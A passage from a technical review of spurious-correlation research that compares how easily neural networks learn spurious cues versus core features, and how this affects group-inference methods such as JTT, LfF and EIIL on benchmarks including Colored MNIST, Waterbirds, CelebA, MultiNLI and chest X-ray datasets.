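| 4 (clearest) | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 20.7% | 41.3% |

On Colored MNIST, changing the colour noise had almost no effect on standard training. The largest standard deviation was only 0.05, probably too small to make one colour look like another. If a network can still easily distinguish the ten colours, the noise won't make it learn the digits sooner.

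As expected, milder corruptions of the photographs did less damage to standard training, and LfF gained less from correcting it. On the version with noise and blur, LfF's gain fell from 20.6 points at the highest severity to 14.9 at the mildest. The gain remained large because models still learned the cue first at every level. Even at the mildest severity, standard training scored more than 40 points below the roughly 80% it had reached without the correlation in the main experiments.

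Severity also affects both the cue and the core feature. Heavy blur is easy to recognize as blur, but it makes the object harder to recognize. A milder corruption therefore weakens the cue and makes the core feature clearer. Since both changes help, lowering the severity would be an efficient way to make the core feature easier to learn than the cue, but the results wouldn't show which change mattered.

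Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on conflicting images alone, but the figures for the least clear cues can't be right. A tenth of the balanced test images are aligned, so the accuracy on aligned images can be calculated from the balanced and conflicting results. For LfF on Colored MNIST at level 1, it would have to be 147%.

### Stronger correlations with the same colours

A cue can also become harmful without becoming easier to see. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* uses Biased-MNIST, in which the background colour matches the digit on a chosen share of training images. The paper also tests a three-step remedy.

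1. Train a first network in the standard way.
2. Group the training images into clusters by the network's internal representations, and treat each cluster as a guess at the colour.
3. Train a second network with a penalty that pushes apart the representations of images in the same cluster and draws together images of the same digit in different clusters.

The table gives accuracy on balanced test data. The last column shows the result when the second network receives the true colours instead of clusters.

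| Colour matches digit | Standard training | Clusters after 10 epochs | Clusters after 80 epochs | True colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 92.9% | 74.4% | 93.9% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 85.9% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 55.3% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

With standard training, the model goes from classifying most digits correctly to chance-level accuracy when the correlation rises by less than one percentage point. The paper gives no exact threshold at which colour turns from benign to malignant. Training without any correlation gave 99.2% accuracy, so by the literal definition colour is already malignant at 99.0%.

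At 99.5%, the network seems to have organized the images by colour early in training and moved towards digits later. The clusters from the tenth epoch are almost as useful as the true colours, while those from the end of training hardly help. The paper also reports that the first network's predictions followed colour most strongly in the early epochs. The cluster results suggest that the network does not simply switch from learning the digit first at 99.0% to learning the colour first at 99.9%. When the correlation was a little weaker, training could still move away from the colour-based solution.

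A model can therefore learn a cue first even if the cue does limited damage by the end of training. An identification model stopped after ten epochs would be more useful here than one trained to the end, even though the model eventually learned most digits under standard training.

The theory also suggests that the higher correlation probably leaves the order unchanged but stops the network from moving on to the digit. The early advantage of a cue depends on the factor $2\alpha-1$, which rises only from 0.98 to 0.998 when the correlation rises from 99.0% to 99.9%. This small rise would reverse the order only if colour and shape were almost equally strong. Once the network has learned the cue, the gradient for the core feature is multiplied by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which falls from 0.040 to 0.004 over the same range. These formulas are for two classes, so they are only a rough guide to ten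 digits. The number of conflicting images also falls, from 600 to 60 in a training set of 60,000.

The choice of network also matters. Nam and colleagues' digit classifier scored only 50.3% at a correlation strength of 99%, compared with 89.1% for the Biased-MNIST classifier. Their network had no convolutions, while the Biased-MNIST classifier was convolutional and so better suited to shapes. The images also differed, since Nam and colleagues coloured the digit and Biased-MNIST colours the background. Correlation strength alone is not enough to predict whether a colour will be harmful.

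#### Measuring reliance on the cue

The paper also offers a way to measure how far a network relies on the cue. Let $\rho$ be the share of images on which colour and digit match, and let $m$ be the share on which the network's prediction matches the colour. If the network gets every aligned image right, its reliance on the cue is

$$\phi=\frac{m-\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The measure $\phi$ is the share of conflicting images that the network assigns to the class suggested by the colour. It is 0 for a perfect digit classifier and 1 for a pure colour classifier. With a correlation strength of 95%, a network whose predictions match the colour on 98% of images has a $\phi$ of 0.6.

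When there are many classes, this measure gives information that an error rate doesn't. Suppose a blurred 3 has the usual colour of a 7. A network that calls it a 7 has probably followed the colour, while one that calls it an 8 has probably misread the shape. With only two classes, every error on a conflicting image agrees with the cue, whatever caused it.

#### Clusters that match the label

The paper also simulated a first network that had learned the core feature by giving the second network digit labels in place of colour labels, at a correlation strength of 99.5%. The first network's clusters would then match the digits, and the penalty would push apart images of the same digit. Accuracy was 72.3%, about the same as with standard training. Random labels lowered it to 66.7%.

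The digit labels did no harm because the method chose the strength of its penalty on a balanced validation set, and the search drove the harmful part towards zero. Tuning JTT with group labels gives it the same protection. The test doesn't show what would happen without such a validation set. Colour also still misled the network in this data, so the test reproduces a bad guess about the groups but not a full core-first setting.

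### More and less reliable labels

Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST, and EIIL failed at the low end, where few labels were flipped. Colour agreed with the recorded label on 85% of the training images at every noise level, so shape and colour were equally predictive when 15% of the labels were flipped.

| Labels flipped | Shape agrees with the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
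| More than 20% | Less than 80% | EIIL matches or beats invariant learning with the true environments |
| 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% | EIIL beats standard training but does worse than invariant learning with the true environments |
| Less than 10% | More than 90% | Standard training does well and EIIL fails |

EIIL outperformed standard training until the share of flipped labels fell to about 10%, although shape was already more predictive than colour below 15%. Somewhere between 10% and 15%, colour still hurt standard training even though it was the less predictive feature, probably because it is easier to learn. The ranges are broad and even occasional use of colour lowers the test score, so this result only suggests that how easy a feature is to learn and how well it predicts the label both matter.

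Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model using validation data that has shifted in the way the user expects. If a model's accuracy drops sharply on this data, it has probably learned a feature that doesn't carry over, and EIIL needs a reference model that has done so. A model that has learned the core feature would lose little accuracy.

### A recipe for a core-first benchmark

A benchmark should vary the cue from much easier to learn than the core feature to much harder, while changing as little else as possible. The settings in the experiments above differ in how well they isolate the cue's difficulty.

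| Setting | Ease of the cue | Core feature | Predictiveness of the cue | Number of conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of a Boolean cue | Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Strength of a tint | Changes | Nearly fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Severity of a corruption | Changes | Ease changes | Fixed | Fixed |
| Correlation strength | May change | Fixed | Changes | Changes |
| Share of flipped labels | Fixed | Predictiveness changes | Fixed | Fixed |

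The degree of a Boolean cue and the strength of a tint are the best settings to vary. For Boolean data, the core feature could remain a staircase of degree 9 while the degree of the cue rises from 3 to 15, using only odd degrees to keep the classes balanced. At a correlation strength of 95%, the first core bit matches the label on 64% of strings, while the first cue bit matches it on 72.5% at degree 3 and 59% at degree 15. The cue should therefore go from easier to learn than the core feature to harder as its degree rises. For images, the colour of a digit could fade from solid to barely visible.

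#### Measure ease before testing the methods

Nam and colleagues' definition of a benign cue depends only on the outcome, so a benchmark needs a separate measure of ease. One option is to train the same network twice on data without the spurious correlation, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, and compare how many updates each task needs to reach, say, 90% accuracy. If the cue needs five times as many updates as the core feature, the network should learn the core feature first at any correlation strength, because imperfect correlation only weakens the cue further.

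The measurement should use the same architecture and starting weights as the main experiment. Pretrained networks should have a separate series, since pretraining can change which feature is easier to learn.

#### Vary the label noise separately

JTT may make no errors on a core-first dataset with clean labels and clear images. The benchmark should therefore repeat each level of cue difficulty with different shares of wrong labels. If the cue agrees with 95% of the recorded labels, the core feature is more predictive than the cue when 2% of labels are flipped, and less predictive when 10% are flipped. The 10% setting includes the important case where the core feature is easier to learn than the cue but less reliable in the training data.

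The cue should agree with the recorded label equally often whether that label is correct or incorrect. Otherwise, incorrect labels would be more common either among examples where the cue agrees with the label or among those where it conflicts, and the network's errors on mislabeled examples would look like evidence about the cue.

#### Hold the rest fixed

The size of the training set, the number of conflicting examples, the architecture and the number of updates should stay the same as the difficulty of the cue varies. Keeping the correlation strength fixed avoids a problem in Biased-MNIST, where a stronger correlation also meant fewer conflicting images to learn from. Image versions of the experiment should have more than two classes, so that researchers can distinguish errors that follow the cue from other errors.

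Each setting also needs many runs. With limited data and a complex parity cue, Qiu and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs, and in many of them the final model used the core feature little. Their staircase runs were much more consistent.

#### Measure the guess as well as the result

The benchmark should record the following for the first network after every epoch:

- its error rates on aligned and conflicting examples
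- the enrichment, containment and Jaccard score of its error set
- the share of the error set with wrong labels
- its reliance on the cue, $\phi$, measured on balanced data with correct labels.

In a dataset of 10,000 images with a correlation strength of 95% and 10% of labels flipped, a pure colour classifier gets exactly the 500 conflicting images wrong, so its enrichment is 20 and its Jaccard score is 1. A pure shape classifier gets the 1,000 mislabelled images wrong. About 50 of these are conflicting, so its enrichment is 1 and its Jaccard score is 0.03. Testing cues of intermediate difficulty would show how quickly the scores fall as the cue gets harder to learn.

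The main result for the final networks is worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled test data. The comparison should include standard training, JTT, LfF, EIIL, a method given the true groups, and a version of JTT that upweights a random set of examples the same size as its error set. If upweighting the error set does no better than upweighting the random set, inferring groups from errors has added nothing to JTT.

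Tuning matters as much as the choice of method, so experiments should report results for three ways of choosing settings. The first uses a validation set with group labels, which may hide the failure by favoring settings close to standard training. The second uses validation data from the same mixture as the training data. The third reuses settings that worked on a dataset where the cue is learned first, as someone might do if they wrongly assumed the same order here.

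A smaller test could reuse Hard Domino, where the label is cat or dog and the cue is truck or car. Swapping them would make truck or car the label without changing the correlation strength or the number of images. If the network learns to distinguish trucks from cars faster than cats from dogs when trained on each task alone, the swapped dataset would be a core-first benchmark made of photographs.

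## What standard benchmarks and real datasets show

Few people have measured how hard the cues in ordinary photographs, online comments or X-rays are to learn, so most of the evidence about learning order there is indirect. One source of evidence is the set of examples an identification model gets wrong. When a dataset records groups, anyone can check which groups those examples belong to.

### Error sets on four common datasets

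Liu and colleagues made this check for JTT, using the group in each dataset that did worst under standard training. In the table, recall is the share of that group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that comes from that group. Enrichment is for that group alone. The last column estimates the share of all training examples that the identification model got wrong, calculated as recall divided by enrichment.

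| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data | Enrichment | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 | 5.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 | 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 | 11% |

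The worst group is over-represented on all four datasets. This is weaker evidence that JTT finds conflicting examples than it seems, because the worst group is only one of several and the breakdown by group differs between datasets.

#### Waterbirds

The error set has about 260 images. The correlation strength and the published group sizes are enough to calculate how many come from each group.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Estimated error rate | Share of error set |
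|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 56 | 15.92 | 88% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 184 | 6.97 | 38% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 2.40 | 13% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 1% |

The network misclassified both kinds of bird far more often on the wrong background, so it was relying heavily on the background when Liu and colleagues stopped training it. Together, the images whose background conflicts with the bird have an enrichment of about 9, out of a possible 20.

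Even so, more than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. They are probably there because waterbirds are the rarer class. The error set also misses about half of the conflicting images, and its Jaccard score is only about 0.31. The score can therefore be low on a dataset where the network seems to learn the cue early.

Another test by Liu and colleagues fits this interpretation. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly when they replaced the conflicting images in the error set with random conflicting images, but it fell a lot when they replaced the aligned images with random aligned ones. Most random aligned images are landbirds on land, so the second swap removes most of the extra weight on waterbirds.

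#### CelebA

The identification model misclassified about 95% of blond men and about half of blond women. A model that labeled everyone non-blond would misclassify all of both groups, and each group would have an enrichment of 6.7 because 15% of the people are blond. The actual enrichments were 10.4 for blond men and 5.4 for blond women. The identification model had therefore begun to recognize blond hair, but mostly on women, which suggests that it was using hair and gender together.

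The other conflicting group, non-blond women, makes up more than 40% of the training data but hardly appears in the error set. The published table lists its enrichment as 0.01, compared with 0.32 for non-blond men. This is odd because the fully trained model was less accurate on non-blond women (95.1%) than on non-blond men (99.3%), so the two values may be swapped in the table. In either case, the enrichment of all conflicting examples together is between 0.2 and 0.5. About three quarters of the images that JTT upweights show blond women, for whom the cue is correct.

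On CelebA, a network can have learned the gender cue and still show an enrichment below 1, which would normally suggest that it had not. Only about a quarter of the women in the dataset are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for women as well as men. A network that had learned only gender would therefore misclassify every blond person and no one else. Its error set would contain no non-blond women, however early it had learned the cue.

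#### CivilComments

Here the error set is almost identical to the toxic class. Every toxic group has nearly the same enrichment, which implies that the identification model misclassified about 96% of toxic comments in these groups, compared with 1% or less of comments in the non-toxic groups. The model labeled nearly everything non-toxic, so it had learned very little beyond which label was more common.

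The identity cue does affect a fully trained model. Liu and colleagues' standard classifier was right on 96.3% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians but on only 74.6% of those that mention Black people. The early model's errors barely reflect the cue. JTT still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, probably because it gave toxic comments six times their usual weight. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone works about as well on this dataset as group DRO, which reached 69.9%.

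#### MultiNLI

The next table gives the estimated error rate of the identification model for each relation between the two sentences.

| Relation | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 6% | 41% |
| Neutral | 67% | 32% |
| Entailment | 34% | 22% |

Negation pushed the model towards answering "contradiction", but the model had also learned part of the task. It got a third of the neutral pairs with negation and two thirds of the entailed pairs with negation right, whereas a model that relied on negation alone would have got nearly all of them wrong.

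If those two groups count as the conflicting examples, they make up about 3% of the error set, 1.8 times their 1.7% share of the training data. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs with no negation word, where this cue is of little use for predicting the label. JTT improved worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, its smallest gain on the four datasets.

The settings that worked for LfF also differ between images and text. Using group labels to tune $q$ in the generalized loss, Liu and colleagues chose 0.5 for both image datasets, 0.1 for MultiNLI and 0.00001 for CivilComments. At 0.00001 the loss is practically the ordinary one, and LfF scored only 1.4 points above standard training on CivilComments. We would expect this if exaggerating the first thing a network learns didn't help on text, but one search over a few values is weak evidence.

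### Much easier cues, and cues that are part of the meaning

The examples JTT handles best resemble those researchers used to develop it. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks tend to use spurious cues that are much simpler than the core feature. They name Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and the common domino images as cases where the cue is trivial to learn by comparison.

Qiu and colleagues found, however, that the inferred groups matched the true ones poorly on every real dataset they tested. (They count Waterbirds as semi-synthetic because its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds.) They suspect that the improvements reported on real data may come from something simpler, such as balancing the classes, which several earlier studies found does about as well as more elaborate methods. The CivilComments error set supports this.

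Qiu and colleagues also report a measurement relevant to CelebA. They retrained the last layer of trained networks on group-balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue. The scores are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Core feature | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Domino images | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.814 | 0.578 |

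In networks trained on CelebA to predict hair colour, the core feature, the internal representations held more usable information about hair colour than about gender, the spurious cue. This training favours hair colour, and the scores describe the end of training, so they don't show which feature was learned first. But in Waterbirds, the background scores as high as the bird, even though those networks were trained to predict the bird. Gender in CelebA therefore doesn't look far easier to learn than hair colour.

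Text fits the theory worse than images do, because the theoretical models keep the core feature and the cue separate. Changing a digit's colour leaves its shape intact, but in a sentence pair the cue is a word that also carries meaning. "The shop never opens on Sundays" contradicts "The shop opens on Sundays" because of "never", so deleting that word removes the cue and also changes the correct label. A network that attends to negation may be using a shortcut or interpreting the sentence correctly, and an early error on a pair with negation doesn't show which.

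The models also assume that the core feature determines the label exactly. Qiu and colleagues point out that labels in MultiNLI and CivilComments can be ambiguous even to annotators. For example, two people may reasonably disagree about whether a sarcastic remark is toxic. However much a network learns, its predictions won't match every recorded label, and some of its errors will be on comments that have no clear answer. Chen and colleagues also found plainly wrong labels in JTT's error sets.

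### Twelve datasets without any group labels

Liu and colleagues' results depend on a validation set with group labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test, with no group labels in either the training or the validation set. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings. They kept the combination with the highest accuracy on the worst *class*, a measure that needs only class labels, and then ran it three times.

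They also sorted the datasets by what makes them difficult: a spurious correlation, rare classes, rare values of some attribute such as a background, or attribute values that appear only in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column is for a method that simply weights each class by the inverse of its size.

| Dataset | Difficulties | Standard training | JTT | LfF | Class weighting |
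|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Correlation, rare attributes, rare classes | 69.1% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 71.9% |
| CelebA | Correlation, rare classes | 57.6% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 69.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Correlation | 82.1% | 82.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Correlation, rare attributes, rare classes | 50.1% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 61.4% |
| CivilComments | Rare attributes, rare classes | 63.2% | 51.0% | 42.2% | 59.3% |
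| MultiNLI | Rare attributes | 66.4% | 65.1% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Rare attributes, rare classes | 41.7% | 60.4% | 13.7% | 73.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Rare attributes | 68.6% | 64.9% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Rare classes | 80.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | Rare and unseen attributes, rare classes | 35.0% | 30.6% | 28.8% | 25.0% |
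| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | Unseen attributes | 76.8% | 77.0% | 70.1% | 76.8% |
| Living17 (unseen kinds of animal) | Unseen attributes | 27.7% | 28.3% | 26.4% | 27.7% |
| Average | | 59.9% | 60.1% | 52.9% | 63.6% |

JTT and standard training perform about equally well on average. JTT's three largest gains are on CheXpert, CXRMultisite and MIMICNotes, which all have rare classes, and class weighting did at least as well on each. JTT gained half a point on MetaShift, the only dataset whose sole listed difficulty is a spurious correlation. LfF did worse than standard training on nine datasets, and its CheXpert result varied widely between runs.

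*Change is Hard* doesn't classify MultiNLI and CivilComments as spurious-correlation datasets, although the JTT paper and many others use them that way. It measures the correlation by how much information the attribute and the label share, and on these two datasets other difficulties dominate. This helps explain why their error sets are so weakly related to the cue.

A loss in the table does not necessarily mean that the network learned the core features first. JTT fell 9 points below standard training on CelebA here, but gained 34 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The learning order is unlikely to differ between the two papers, since they used the same dataset and the same kind of network. The researchers chose the settings differently, and perhaps some implementation details also differed. The results show that JTT and LfF are unreliable without group labels, but not why.

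### What makes a benchmark valid

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results and found that methods that do well on Waterbirds tend to do badly on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only the last layer, came second to last on NICO++.

This disagreement may partly be noise. NICO++ has 60 classes and six settings, so its groups are small, and some have no training images. The ranking also depends on which group labels are available. In the results above, where no group labels are available, the same last-layer method came first on both datasets.

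Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind.

- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks on which the cue causes a similar amount of difficulty.

The third requirement needs a measure of that difficulty. Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare how well the two models explain the labels of the worst group in the test set:

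$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{standard model})}.$$

Discouraging use of the cue makes no difference to the worst group when $K$ is near zero, but helps it a lot when $K$ is high. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the correlation was stronger or the bird was noisier, and fell when the background was noisier.

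The next table gives their results. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The agreement score is high when a benchmark agrees most with other benchmarks whose $K$ is close to its own.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
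| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG meets none of the three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but not the third. The MultiNLI result is less certain than the Animals vs. Plants result, because Bell and colleagues say that $K$ can't be compared between image and language networks, and CivilComments is the only other benchmark available for comparison that isn't made of images.

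Bell and colleagues designed $K$ to combine the strength of the correlation, the difficulty of the cue and the difficulty of the core feature. Different mixtures of the three can give the same value, so $K$ does not measure learning order. Rare classes can also raise $K$, because weighting by group size gives more weight to rare labels too. This may partly explain why CelebA has the highest $K$ in the table, even though gender doesn't seem much easier to learn there than hair colour.

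A low $K$ is just as ambiguous. A core-first dataset should have one, since a network that ignores the cue gains nothing from reweighting, but so should a dataset where the correlation is weak or reweighting doesn't work. For example, Bell and colleagues found a low $K$ on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image classifiers do worse on photographs from non-Western regions, and the low $K$ suggests that most of the difficulty comes from something other than a spurious correlation with region.

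Animals vs. Plants is the closest thing to a core-first benchmark made of real photographs. Bell and colleagues built it to check their measure. The label is whether a picture shows an animal or a plant, and the spurious cue is whether it comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features easily told animals from plants but did no better than chance on the region. The 22 methods they compared differed little in worst-group accuracy, and the best reached 91.8%. Inferring groups from errors therefore can't have reduced accuracy drastically, though the small spread doesn't rule out a loss of several points for JTT or LfF.

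### Prediction depth and chest X-rays

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured the difficulty of cues using prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to settle on an answer for an image.

1. Record the network's internal representation of the image at every layer, along with those of a sample of training images.
2. At each layer, predict a label from the training images whose representations are nearest.
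3. Find the earliest layer after which the prediction no longer changes.

An image with a low depth is easy for the network being measured, and the average depth over a dataset gives the difficulty of the task. The same cue can be easy for one architecture and hard for another. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch that appears in the left corner of even digits and the right corner of odd ones. An ordinary network learns to use the patch, but a network that processes pieces of the image without regard to their position can't distinguish the two corners.

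They first tested the idea on domino images, with the spurious cue in the top picture and the core feature in the bottom one. The cue agreed with the label on *every* training image, unlike in most experiments of this kind. They then blanked out the top picture and measured accuracy using only the bottom one. These are the results for a ResNet-18.

| Cue (depth) | Core feature (depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
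|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.8% |

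When the cue was harder to learn than the core feature, the network ignored it almost completely, even though it predicted the label perfectly. When the cue was easier, the network did little better than guessing without it, except in the last row, where results varied widely between runs. The cue and the core feature were equally predictive throughout, so ease of learning probably explains the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that core-first settings exist, but it can't show what JTT does in them because the data had no conflicting examples.

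#### X-rays from two sources

Murali and colleagues then studied cues that earlier work had identified as a problem in medical images. In one dataset, the X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one collection and those of other patients from another. In a second, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one source and 90% of the healthy cases from a different one. A network can do well on either dataset by recognizing where an image came from.

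Both networks reached their final prediction for many images within the first four layers. Pneumonia and COVID-19 are hard for people to recognize on an X-ray, so reaching one this early is suspicious. Heat maps showed areas outside the lungs influencing these layers. The peak in prediction depth at these early layers was visible by the second pass through the training data.

#### Chest drains

The third case is closer to ordinary medical data, because all the images come from one collection, released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a drain on the X-ray strongly suggests that the patient has it. But the drain doesn't help detect the condition in patients who are still waiting for a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet.

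Murali and colleagues measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without one, both compared with the same healthy group. This area is the chance that the network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. In the first pass through the data, prediction depth already had peaks at layers 4 and 40 of a 121-layer network that hardly changed afterwards. Heat maps showed the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. A later peak, at layer 88, grew slowly as the network learned the harder images.

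Average prediction depth was 53 when all the patients with the condition had drains and 75 when none did. This fits the view that the network learns the cue first, but patients with drains may also have larger collapses, which would be easier to see whether or not the network noticed the drain. The heat maps make it unlikely that severity explains the whole difference.

All the real medical cues in the paper were easy to learn and harmful. The harder, harmless cues appear only in the domino images. This is to be expected given how Murali and colleagues chose their medical examples, so it is weak evidence of how often harmless cues occur in hospitals.

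### Other reasons for a poor guess

On several of these datasets, the error sets match the conflicting examples poorly. This can happen because the network learned the core feature first, but it can also happen for many other reasons.

- **Rare labels.** Early in training, a network may simply favour the common class, as it did on CivilComments.
- **A cue that never changes the best guess.** On CelebA, the better guess is "not blond" for both genders.
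- **Wrong or ambiguous labels.** These produce errors whichever feature the network has learned.
- **Learning both features at once.** This is what the MultiNLI errors suggest, and it also happened on Hard Domino.
- **Stopping at the wrong time.** On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results from JTT when they stopped the first network after 40 to 60 epochs, and worse ones when they stopped it much earlier or later. By then it may have memorized the minority examples.
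- **Pretraining.** A network that starts with good features for the core task may never go through a phase in which it relies on the cue alone.

Rare classes can also cause the reverse mistake, by producing high enrichment when the model did not learn the cue first. Separating the explanations requires comparing aligned and conflicting examples within each class at several points in training. Liu and colleagues' group tables allow this within-class comparison, but at only one point in training per dataset. On Waterbirds, the comparison supports the explanation that the model learned the cue first.

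### How the choice of benchmarks affects the picture

Researchers adopt a dataset as a benchmark for spurious correlations because standard training fails on it. Liu and colleagues chose four datasets on which earlier work had found poor worst-group performance, and Bell and colleagues formally require such failure. This makes sense for comparing remedies, since a remedy has little to improve when standard training already works. But a network that learns the core feature first will often do well on every group, in which case researchers don't publish the dataset as a benchmark.

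A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 datasets have a spurious correlation, half cue-first and half core-first. If standard training fails noticeably on 80% of the cue-first datasets and 10% of the core-first ones, 45 datasets become benchmarks, and 40 of those are cue-first. Someone who looked only at benchmarks would put the cue-first share at 89% instead of 50%.

Failures on benchmarks may also be less severe than early papers suggested. In a 2023 benchmark paper, Joshi and co-authors introduced SpuCoAnimals, a more realistic dataset of animal photographs. According to Bell and colleagues, they found that standard training can be surprisingly robust when tuned well enough.

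The table below brings together the evidence on learning order.

| Dataset | Evidence | Learning order |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, solid colours | Nam and colleagues' swaps of label and cue; Qiu and colleagues call the cue much easier | Cue first |
| Waterbirds | More errors on the wrong background within each class; Qiu and colleagues call the cue much easier | Cue first |
| COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays from two sources | Early layers respond to areas outside the lungs | Probably cue first |
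| NIH X-rays with chest drains | Early layers respond to drains from the first epoch | Probably cue first |
| CelebA | Early errors reflect both hair and gender; trained features favour hair | No clear order |
| MultiNLI | Early errors reflect both negation and meaning | No clear order |
| CivilComments | Early errors follow the label | Not measured |
| NICO++ and Dollar Street | Low $K$ | Not measured |
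| MetaShift, ImageNetBG, Living17, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite | Accuracy or $K$ after training | Not measured |
| Animals vs. Plants | Pretrained features reveal the label but not the region | Probably core first |
| Domino images with a harder cue on top | Prediction depth; accuracy without the cue | Core first |

Researchers built both core-first datasets to have a cue that is hard to learn. None of these studies counts how often such cues occur in the training data of deployed systems, and a count based on benchmarks would be too low. Mixed cases may be the more pressing concern for users of JTT and LfF, because researchers already test these methods on CelebA and MultiNLI.

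## Language tasks that measure the strength of both features

Several experiments with language models first measure separately how hard the cue and the core feature are to learn, then train a model on data where the two occur together and check which one it uses. Nobody took this first measurement for datasets like MultiNLI, which is partly why the learning order there is unclear.

### Extractability before fine-tuning

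Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) began *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* with a puzzle about BERT, an early pretrained language model. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) on MultiNLI, BERT judges that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. Yet a simple classifier can tell from BERT's internal representations who followed whom, with over 90% accuracy. Overlap is also an imperfect guide, since 10% of the training pairs with overlap are not labelled as entailment.

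They hypothesized that a model uses whichever feature is easier to extract from its pretrained representations, unless the training data contain enough evidence against using it. They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs.

1. Divide the examples into blocks of increasing size.
2. Train the model to detect the feature, using only the blocks already transmitted.
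3. Add up the cost of the labels in the next block, then repeat with that block included.

Encoding a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. A label predicted at 50% takes one bit and one predicted at 99% takes 0.014 bits, so a feature that the model learns after a few examples has a low total. The total in effect measures how quickly the model learns one feature by itself. The ratio MDL(cue)/MDL(core) is above 1 when the core feature is easier to learn.

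The training data mostly contained examples with both features or neither. Lovering and colleagues replaced between 0% and 50% of them with conflicting examples, in which the cue appeared without the core feature.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 examples were conflicting. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the cue, the network failed even with a large share of conflicting examples.

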